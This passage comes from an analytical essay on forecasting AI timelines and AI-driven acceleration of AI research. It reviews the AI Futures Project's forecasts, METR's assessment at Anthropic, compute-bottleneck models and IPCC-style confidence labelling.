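Because of the last row, every date from the model since August is a conditional finding that assumes companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier versions were unclear about this assumption, and some of the forecasters interpreted the question differently from the model's documentation.

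### Parameters from data and from judgement

In August, the forecasters added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they trust most, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

| Parameter | Median estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the time horizon | 4 months (Kokotajlo), 4.5 months (Lifland) | METR's data, with some judgement |
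| Time horizon an Automated Coder needs | 1 year at 80% success (Kokotajlo) | Judgement |
| Present coding uplift | 2× (Kokotajlo) | Surveys, a trial and judgement |
| Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | 5 months (Kokotajlo) | Staff surveys and judgement |
| Uplift at the Automated Coder | 20× in a simple version, 32× in the full model | Judgement and model structure |
| Growth of revenue with capability | 10× for every 15 ECI points | Company revenue |
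| Revenue at the Automated Coder | Each forecaster's guess | Judgement |

There are at least some data for present values and growth rates. The level at which coding counts as fully automated is a judgement under every method. This matters less for uplift than for the time horizon, as a short calculation shows. If (uplift − 1) grows exponentially, the wait for an Automated Coder is

months = *D* × log₂[(*U*\* − 1) / (*U* − 1)]

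where *D* is the doubling time, *U* the present uplift and *U*\* the uplift required. The table starts from Kokotajlo's estimates in August 2026 and changes one at a time.

| Assumption | Months | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 2× now, doubling in 5 months, 20× required | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.2× now | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4× now | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling in 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
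| 32× required | 25 | September 2028 |

Raising the required uplift from 20× to 32× delays the forecast date by less than four months, whereas different values for the present uplift can move it by well over a year. The present uplift is therefore the most important number, and researchers could measure it, at least in principle.

In practice they have struggled. Kokotajlo's 2× speed-up lies between a METR trial that found 1.04× to 1.2× and a survey in which Anthropic staff reported an average of 4×. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, called the trial an unreliable signal because a growing number of developers had declined to take part, not wanting to work without AI. Their absence probably made the measured speed-up too low. The Anthropic staff, by contrast, probably overestimate their own speed-up.

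### From model output to overall forecast

The forecasters adjust the model's output before publishing their forecasts. The AI Futures Project's August update explains these adjustments more fully than the 2025 forecast that titotal criticised.

As in 2025, Lifland moved the date later to allow for unknown errors, but by less because the new model had been tested more. Lifland also allowed for data shortages. Kokotajlo moved the date one month earlier. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and cut its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

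Halstead did not say how the size of the cut was chosen, but the method that Ord and colleagues proposed for flawed arguments can show what it implies. Suppose the model has a 75% chance of being adequate. Halstead's figures then follow if an Automated Coder has a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 when the model is inadequate, and a 50% chance by 2035:

0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60%

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 80%

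Other combinations would give the same totals. In a traceable account, the forecaster would state which combination they had in mind, so that a reader who trusts the model less could recalculate the answer.

Kokotajlo also became slightly more confident because the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. One person chose the uncertain values for all three methods, and the authors acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing. All three methods also use the same simulation of how effective compute grows, so if it leaves out a serious delay, all three dates are too early.

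### What the revisions show

The published medians have moved by years in both directions. The April 2025 milestone was a superhuman coder, which is slightly more demanding than an Automated Coder.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| December 2025 model | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
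| Before November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

A revision is not a fault in itself, since new data should change a forecast. To use the record as evidence of structural uncertainty, a reader has to separate changes in the data from changes in the model or in the forecaster's judgement. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives reasons of each kind for the early 2026 move. METR had released a new version of its measurements, and new models had continued the fast trend. But Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, after being impressed by one new model. At four months per doubling, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months:

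log₂(3) × 4 = 6.3 months

The December 2025 revision is better evidence of structural uncertainty because it came mainly from a change in the model. The earlier model's range did not cover the whole uncertainty, since it left out a change that the model's designers made within nine months.

The forecasters changed their dates only a little in the August update and said they felt somewhat more confident. Their model failed a test less than three months later, when METR estimated that Anthropic's AI systems were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly because of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that this meant a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Even the fastest of the August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

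Bayes' rule gives a sense of how much this should count against the model. Suppose someone had thought the model three times as likely to be adequate as not, and that a better model would have given the speed-up a 25% chance. The odds fall from 3 to

3 × (0.04 / 0.25) = 0.48

so the model now has about a one in three chance of being adequate. The surprise could instead lie in the 1.7 figure. As 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out, a public curve supports the overall 1.9-fold increase, but there is much less public evidence for how much of it came from AI.

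The forecasters then estimated the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Median or central date | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 | Further speed-up from automation |
| Extend staff reports of uplift | Mid 2028 | Further speed-up, and errors in the reports |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 | Further speed-up from automation |
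| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Changes in that trend |
| Keep only the model runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 | Errors in the model's structure |

The last method needs the most caution. It discards nearly all the simulated runs and forecasts from the few that remain. This is a sensible correction if the model underestimated the speed-up because some of its parameters were wrong. But if the model did so because it lacked a process, the remaining runs may match the data for the wrong reason, as in Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan's example of the machine with friction. The result is also sensitive to single observations. The dates moved later when the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026.

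Lifland and colleagues examined several explanations for the model's failure but reached no strong conclusion. They all still concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agrees with the direction of the change, but puts the chance somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

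The choice of indicator matters too. In August, the forecasters averaged many indicators and judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had published the year before. In November, they used a single measure and judged the speed-up from AI to be five months ahead of the scenario.

### The difficulty of real work

Naam argues in a November 2026 essay that the forecasts are wrong in the opposite direction, because they leave out how messy real work is. Test designers need tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, but researchers at an AI company often give vague instructions, use tools that break, and work on problems that may have no solution.

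Google and OpenAI have published records of how their AI agents perform on such work. Naam estimates that Google's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes, and that OpenAI's do so on tasks of about 16 minutes. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Time horizons converted from ECI scores are roughly 6 hours, or 41 times Google's figure, and 9 hours, or 33 times OpenAI's.

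Some of that gap was expected, because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the code can be up to ten times faster. Even after allowing for a factor of ten, OpenAI's figure would still be more than three times too short. According to a comment on titotal's critique, the original *AI 2027* forecast also tried to allow for the difference between clean test tasks and real ones, though the commenter thought the allowance might be too small.

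If the gap stays the same size, it only delays the forecast, even if the gap is large. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which is a delay of 20 months if each doubling takes four months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If that continues, the trend in test scores will overestimate progress on real work by more every month.

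The best reply comes from the same company's data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for research tasks of different lengths:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates doubled in seven months on two-to-four-hour tasks and almost tripled on longer ones. That is hard to call slow, but a rough calculation reconciles it with Naam's claim. The calculation places each group at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draws METR's curve through the two points for each month.

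| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| *β* | 1.0 | 0.66 | – |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as forecasters assume for METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The curve became flatter because the agents improved a great deal on long tasks but still failed at many short ones. The exact figures are not reliable, because there are only two points per month and the 80% horizon lies well outside them. But the calculation shows that whether AI appears to be improving quickly at real work can depend on the success rate chosen.

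Differences between kinds of work probably explain some of the flatness. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Pooling easy and hard kinds of work flattens the curve, and a single time horizon then describes none of them well.

Which horizon matters depends on the finding. A person can check an agent's work and retry the failures, so a 50% success rate on a three-hour task may save a researcher a lot of time. Under full automation, nobody does this checking, and a chain of ten steps that each succeed 80% of the time succeeds only 11% of the time if nothing catches the errors. Naam's figures are therefore stronger evidence against early dates for replacing researchers than against the claim that AI already speeds up their work.

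Checking takes time, however. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI agents raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry over to finished software. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of code needed revision. A forecast that multiplies coding speed by a constant leaves out this bottleneck, although a measure of how fast the company's models improve would include its effect.

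Naam's evidence is strong enough to show that METR's horizon is not the length of job an AI researcher could hand over to a model. It does not settle whether the difficulty of real work will hold back research feedback, because the published success rates cover less than a year, and the tasks may have changed as researchers learned to delegate harder ones. A forecaster who extends the trend should state that it leaves out both the difficulty of real work and research feedback. These push the forecast in opposite directions, but nobody has shown that they cancel out.

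### How few independent forecasts there are

In April 2026, the research organisation RAND published *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of methods for forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that forecasters rely on a narrow set of methods and disciplines, that the field's influential models lack independent validation, and that few of its forecasts have already come true or failed. Language models wrote most of the review's text under the direction of human researchers, who checked and revised it.

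Surveys of AI researchers do not make up for what the forecasts leave out. In the most recent large survey that the review covers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a long time for that. Framing a question differently, while keeping the same definition, can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. The survey also dates from 2023, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that experts have since tended to underestimate the speed of progress.

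Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues think this strengthens the case for those dates. That is reasonable up to a point, because the methods differ. But the people who answer surveys and trade in prediction markets can read the published models, and several of those models use METR's data. In November 2026, one METR report moved many forecasts within days. An author who treated each of those forecasts as separate evidence would count that report several times.

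## Label forecasts that depend on AI speeding up AI research

METR tried to measure research feedback inside an AI company, and its report changed many forecasts in November 2026. The conclusions the report can support depend on how the feedback works, because a company's pace of progress can double once without continuing to accelerate.

### How research feedback grows or fades

Two things can weaken the loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Researchers use up the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work. They also have to test their ideas, so a company with unlimited AI researchers could still run short of computing power for experiments.

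Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, represent both limits with two equations. The first gives the rate at which algorithms improve:

d*A*/d*t* = *θ* × *A*^*φ* × *F*^*λ*

The second gives the research effort *F* that a company gets from its computing power and its labour:

*F* = [*γ* × *K*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*) + (1 − *γ*) × *L*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1))

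| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *A* | Quality of the company's algorithms |
| *θ* | A constant that sets how productive research is |
| *φ* | Effect of past progress on new progress. Below 1, further proportional improvements get harder to find. Above 1, they get easier. |
| *λ* | Effect of working in parallel. At 1, doubling the effort doubles the output. Below 1, it yields less. |
| *K* | Computing power for experiments |
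| *L* | Research labour, human and AI |
| *γ* | Weight of computing power relative to labour, between 0 and 1 |
| *σ* | Elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other |

Economists call the second equation a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. If *σ* is above 1, clever researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it is below 1, each input is of little use without the other. If it equals 1, the formula becomes *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1 − *γ*), the Cobb-Douglas form.

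Once AI systems can replace human researchers, *L* is the number of people plus the number of AI copies the company can run. Better algorithms let the company run more copies on the same chips, so a rise in *A* increases *L*, which raises *A* further.

Suppose that *K* and *L* both start at 1, that they have equal weight (*γ* = 0.5) and that *λ* is 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, the second equation reduces to

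*F* = 2*L* / (*L* + 1)

Ten times as much labour makes research 1.82 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it 1.98 times as fast. No amount of labour can make it more than twice as fast, because the company's computing power stays the same. The table compares other elasticities.

| Elasticity | 2× labour | 10× labour | 100× labour | 1,000× labour | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33× | 1.8× | 1.98× | 2.0× | 2× |
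| 0.8 | 1.39× | 2.7× | 5.3× | 8.3× | 16× |
| 1 | 1.41× | 3.2× | 10× | 32× | None |
| 2 | 1.46× | 4.3× | 30× | 266× | None |

An elasticity of 0.8 allows research to run up to 16 times as fast, so the speed-up could be large even if computing power is a bottleneck.

### Can feedback outrun diminishing returns?

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has argued that AI progress could keep accelerating as AI speeds up AI research. In its simplest form, the argument leaves out computing power and depends on whether better algorithms add AI labour faster than ideas get harder to find. In Whitfill and Wu's notation, progress keeps accelerating if *φ* + *λ* is greater than 1, given an elasticity above 1.

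Suppose *λ* is 0.8. If *φ* is 0.4, *λ* + *φ* is 1.2, and each doubling of algorithmic quality eventually takes 13% less time than the one before. If *φ* is 0, the sum is 0.8 and each doubling takes 15% longer, so progress slows down even though AI does all the work. Whitfill and Wu describe the evidence on this sum as imperfect and mixed, which is a serious problem because whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether the sum is above or below 1.

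The other main objection is that limited computing power could hold back progress. At an elasticity of 1, the condition for acceleration becomes *φ* + (1 − *γ*)*λ* > 1. With equal weights, the first case above gives 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so progress slows down instead of accelerating. At an elasticity below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if *φ* is above 1. A fixed team of humans could then set off the same explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

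People who expect an explosion can reply that AI researchers might need less computing power because they choose their experiments better or learn more from small ones. They can also point out that feedback can matter even if it eventually fades. If automation makes research five times as fast for only a year, the company still makes as much progress in that year as it would have made in five years at its old pace.

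### Four companies, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants to keep its costs down will buy more computing power per employee when computing power gets cheaper relative to wages. How strongly it responds shows how easily one can replace the other:

ln(*K*/*L*) = *σ* × ln(wage / price of computing power) + constant

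A second version used the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models instead of computing power. Computing power became much cheaper over the period, but the models grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages.

| Input combined with labour | Estimated elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2.58 | 0.34 |
| Experiments at the size of the largest models | −0.10 | 0.18 |

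The first estimate implies that labour can easily replace computing power. The second is below zero, which is impossible in the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two standard errors are small compared with the gap between the estimates because neither includes the uncertainty about whether Whitfill and Wu chose the right input. That uncertainty is structural, so more data of the same kind would not remove it.

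Neither version is clearly better. The first has better data, but if it were right, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate, and it did. The second assumes that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio taken from a report about OpenAI in 2024. Whitfill and Wu warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which probably helps explain why the second version fits the data almost perfectly. Both versions have only 27 observations, one per company per year.

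### What experiments could settle

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have argued that this debate needs experiments. In the spending data, wages, chip prices and model sizes all changed together, so nobody can tell which change the companies were responding to. An experimenter could vary one of them while holding the others fixed.

For example, a company could randomly assign different amounts of computing power to its research teams. Large differences would be more informative than small ones. Doubling a team's labour would make it between 1.33 and 1.46 times as productive at the elasticities in the earlier table, and those results would be hard to tell apart in a trial with a few dozen teams. Cutting a team's computing power to a tenth would reduce its output to 18% of the original with an elasticity of 0.5, 27% with 0.8, 32% with 1 and 43% with 2. Cutting computing power is also easier than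 hiring ten times as many researchers.

Another experiment could test whether small trials can replace large ones. Teams would look for better algorithms using only small models, and the company would then try those algorithms on a large model. If most of the gains carried over, a shortage of large experiments would matter less.

Such trials need participants who accept the conditions. METR's earlier trial of programmers had problems because many refused to work without AI, and METR (2026) suggested that participants would comply better in shorter, more intensive experiments.

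Even a perfect trial could not reproduce a fully automated laboratory. AI copies might increase research labour a thousandfold, far outside the range of any trial, and the elasticity might change as labour increases. A team that loses its computing power for two months can still borrow discoveries from colleagues who kept theirs, which would make computing power look less necessary than it is. Two months is also too short to use up many ideas, so the trial would provide little evidence about *φ*. An author could use the results to narrow a bound on the next year or two, but would still need judgement for later years.

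### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR instead looked for signs of feedback already under way. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. The staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

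METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data included three models that Anthropic had not released. An earlier estimate, made without the newest results, was 1.7.

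The confidence interval doesn't capture all the uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

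METR also listed reasons its estimate could be wrong in either direction. It could be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress was unusually slow from 2023 to 2025. It could be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again, and because the index has sometimes understated how fast AI's real-world effects were growing.

METR's best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. This gives a speed-up from AI alone of

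1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

The result depends heavily on both numbers. If the overall figure is 1.3 and AI accounts for half of the acceleration, the speed-up from AI is 1.15. If the overall figure is 3 and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the speed-up from AI is 2.6.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration a year later. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, though there were some signs that AI systems would soon contribute more on their own.

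### Redactions and independence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would hurt the company commercially and help others go faster.

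Readers cannot see what the IPCC would call the finding's traceable account. Being hidden doesn't make the evidence weak, because METR's staff examined it. But an outside author should count it as one expert judgement, whereas several published datasets could have counted separately. METR also reports substantial disagreement within its team, and the evidence it saw often had more than one plausible interpretation.

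Critics also question METR's independence because, as Mother Jones notes, its access depends on Anthropic's policies. This dependence is a good reason to want auditors with a legal right of access, but it is weaker evidence that METR slanted this result, because METR criticised Anthropic in the same investigation. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

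The result also surprised people who had studied the question. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold speed-up of labour at Anthropic very unlikely. According to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. People who report the opposite of what they expected are less likely to have been biased towards that result.

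### Is AI the cause?

Growth in test scores can double without much automation of AI research, so faster growth alone doesn't show what caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best score on its index had almost doubled once before, in April 2024. That acceleration coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning. But METR's baseline begins at about the same time, so the acceleration METR measured is in addition to most of the earlier one.

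Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a more specific objection. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, which METR's remark about training compute does not rule out. Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration is then below 50%. The example uses the formula

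software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. AI's share is then roughly 44% (55% of METR's 80%), and the speed-up from AI falls from 1.72 to about 1.4.

Forecasters can reasonably count extra chips that the company bought because of AI if they want to know what would have happened without AI, but not if they want to know whether the feedback will sustain itself. This is because better algorithms immediately produce more AI researchers but don't produce more chips.

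Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from overall progress to estimate how much faster the researchers must be working. Training compute contributes to overall progress but did not speed up, so software progress must have sped up by more than overall progress did, perhaps to 2.5 to 3 times its earlier rate. That range would follow if software had previously supplied half to two thirds of progress. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

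Experiments need computing power as well as labour. If the two matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Ideas have become harder to find in the meantime, so Cotra estimates that about 10 times as much labour is needed.

This depends almost entirely on the elasticity. Before allowing for harder ideas, the same speed-up of 2 to 3 times would need 3 to 6 times the labour with an elasticity of 2, and 5 to 14 times with 0.8. With 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough. METR's result therefore seems to count against a low elasticity, unless research compute also sped up. If Tadepalli is right that it did, the result is compatible with a severe bottleneck.

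Cotra notes that the 10-fold estimate is close to what Anthropic's staff say. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average. This agreement should carry little weight. The ratings came from informal polls, and METR treated them as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey in May for its small sample and question framing.

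### Four findings labelled twice

Researchers can now partly measure how much AI speeds up AI research, so some confidence labels can be higher. The table uses the same wording for both dates. "Progress" means improvement on well-specified tasks. The second and fourth findings assume that nobody deliberately slows AI research. This assumption matters because Anthropic's chief executive has called for such a slowdown. These labels are judgements, as are those for the fish findings.

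| Finding | Early 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes progress at Anthropic at least 10% faster than it would be without AI. | Low confidence | High confidence |
| Over the next 12 months, progress at Anthropic will average at least 1.5 times its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. | Very low confidence | Medium confidence |
| Once AI does nearly all the research, each doubling of algorithmic quality will take less time than the last, even with computing power held constant. | No level (limited evidence, low agreement) | Low confidence |
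| A leading company will have a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. | Very low confidence | About as likely as not (low confidence) |

#### AI speeds up research at one company

In early 2025, the strongest argument for a "medium" label was that programmers at AI companies already used AI widely and believed it helped. But nobody had measured its effect on research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI had contributed no research labour before 2025, with 2024 as the only borderline year. An author could have defended "very low" on that basis.

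A trial later in 2025 showed that caution was reasonable. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that experienced open-source developers in METR's trial took 19% longer with AI, although they thought it had made them faster. The trial did not cover AI companies, and an author in early 2025 could not have known its result, but it shows that the developers' own impressions were unreliable.

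The forecast for December 2026 merits "high" confidence because its threshold is modest, a speed-up of 1.1. Even after accounting for Tadepalli's objection, the speed-up is about 1.4. METR also measured acceleration since 2025, so any help AI gave before then would add to the speed-up it measured.

The label could be "very high" because the test scores, the interviews and the company's own statement all agree, although they come from one company and largely through one evaluator. It could instead be "medium" because METR's lowest alternative analysis gave an overall figure of only 1.1, and the evidence for AI's share is mostly hidden. If AI caused half of a 1.1-fold acceleration, that would support a speed-up of only 5%.

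The label also depends on the 10% threshold. A forecast of "at least 50% faster" deserves no more than medium confidence, because METR's central estimate is at least 50% but Tadepalli's corrected estimate is lower than that.

#### The speed-up will last another year

An author in early 2025 would have been forecasting a 50% jump in pace from a process that nobody had yet detected. The arrival of reasoning models gave a reason to expect faster progress, which might have justified a confidence label of "low". Otherwise, the sensible options were to label the finding "very low" or leave it out.

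The case for a "high" label for December 2026 is that Anthropic appears to have passed the threshold already and only needs to stay above it. METR's central estimate is well above 1.5, and METR saw no sign of a serious shortage of ideas, computing power or data in the next 12 months.

But METR was not confident about the shortages, because its understanding of them had changed several times during the investigation. Cotra's argument also counts against the finding. The faster a company uses up ideas, the more labour AI has to add just to keep progress at the same pace, since the human staff grows no faster than before. A reader who trusts the comparison with all developers has the strongest case for "low", because 1.4 is already below the threshold. "Medium" seems right because the main threats are plausible but would have to take effect quickly.

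#### The speed-up will become self-sustaining

In early 2025, arguments about AI speeding up AI research depended on quantities that nobody had measured in an AI company. Specialists could not bound the effect, so the finding met the IPCC's criterion A and an author had no good reason to assign it any confidence level. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, published that August, did not settle the question.

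Of the four decisions in December 2026, this is the closest. Nobody has yet observed a laboratory in which AI does nearly all the research, and computing power has not stayed constant, so one could still withhold the label. METR's failure to find bottlenecks would not persuade me on its own, because rising computing power could hide one.

Authors can now judge the support for these forecasts. A company has roughly doubled its pace, and AI probably contributed a good deal of that increase. The remaining doubt is mainly about the elasticity and the rate at which ideas get harder to find, both of which researchers can partly test. The support is weak, but the possibility is serious enough to report at low confidence.

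Cotra's argument supports a "medium" label. If researchers already work about ten times as fast and progress has not faded, the feedback may be strong enough to compound, and a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But that extrapolation assumes an elasticity of 1, and one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates is close to zero, which supports a "very low" label.

The finding is for constant computing power, which is a stricter condition than a safety planner needs. Companies will keep buying chips, so progress could keep accelerating even if feedback through software alone would fade.

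#### A Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027

In early 2025, a forecast of 2027 assumed that AI would rapidly speed up AI research, an effect nobody had measured, and that AI systems would develop research judgement they had not yet shown. A "low" confidence label was defensible because some forecasters had detailed reasons for such a date, but their models depended heavily on their own judgement.

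By December 2026, an author can attempt a probability. Suppose there is a 50–75% chance that the recent growth in AI's contribution continues through 2027. If it does, suppose the milestone has a 60–75% chance of arriving in time, and otherwise a 10–20% chance. Then

lower end = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 35%

upper end = 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 61%

The whole range lies within "about as likely as not". The term is allowed here because readers can recalculate the judgement it expresses, but the inputs have too little support for more than low confidence.

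The AI Futures Project's forecasters concluded in November that this was "likely", and several of their methods gave dates in 2027. But those methods share data and assumptions, and AI agents still fail at many short research tasks when nobody checks their work, which are reasons to choose "unlikely". A reader who gives the recent growth only a 30% chance of continuing, and keeps the other inputs, would get a probability of 25–37%.

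## Word the label, then revise and score it

Readers who see "very likely" in a report rarely think of 90%. An author who has chosen a label therefore still has to make its wording clear to readers and precise enough to check later.

### How readers interpret the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked people to read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and put a number on each probability term. The answers differed significantly from the IPCC's definitions, even when readers had access to those definitions. The participants all came from one university, but a nationally representative American sample gave the same result in 2012, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014).

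*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger, later survey, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight IPCC sentences and estimated the probability that each one expressed. Some were given the IPCC's guide for converting terms to probabilities, while the others saw the range inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In every sample, people placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The table gives the share of estimates that fell within the IPCC's range.

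| Term | IPCC range | Range in a separate table | Range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 19% | 37% |

Fordham University reported that most participants took "very likely" to mean about 70%. A manager who reads that a stock will "very likely" stay above its safe limit may therefore infer a 30% chance that it will fall below, when the authors meant at most 10%. Authors often lower "very likely" to "likely" to allow for a process missing from the model, and readers then unknowingly discount the finding a second time.

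Putting each term's numerical range in the sentence roughly doubled correct readings of the two extreme terms and takes almost no effort, so authors should always do it. But for every term, more than half of the estimates still fell outside the range.

A more radical remedy is to change the definitions. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) derived new ranges from what people say the words mean in everyday use. Budescu reports that about 40% of estimates by Australian and British readers matched these ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. This is partly because the IPCC's ranges for the extreme terms are narrow, and estimates are more likely to fall within a wider range. New definitions would also make old and new reports hard to compare, as happened when the IPCC removed the numbers from its confidence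 scale.

### How experts and IPCC authors use the scales

Specialists do better than the public, but by less than one might hope. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed experts who were contributing to IPCC reports in 2018. The survey was opened by 346 experts, and between 210 and 247 answered each question about confidence levels. The experts also gave a probability range for each of four combinations of terms. The table shows how many of their ranges fell inside the IPCC's.

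| Combination | Ranges that matched the guidance |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
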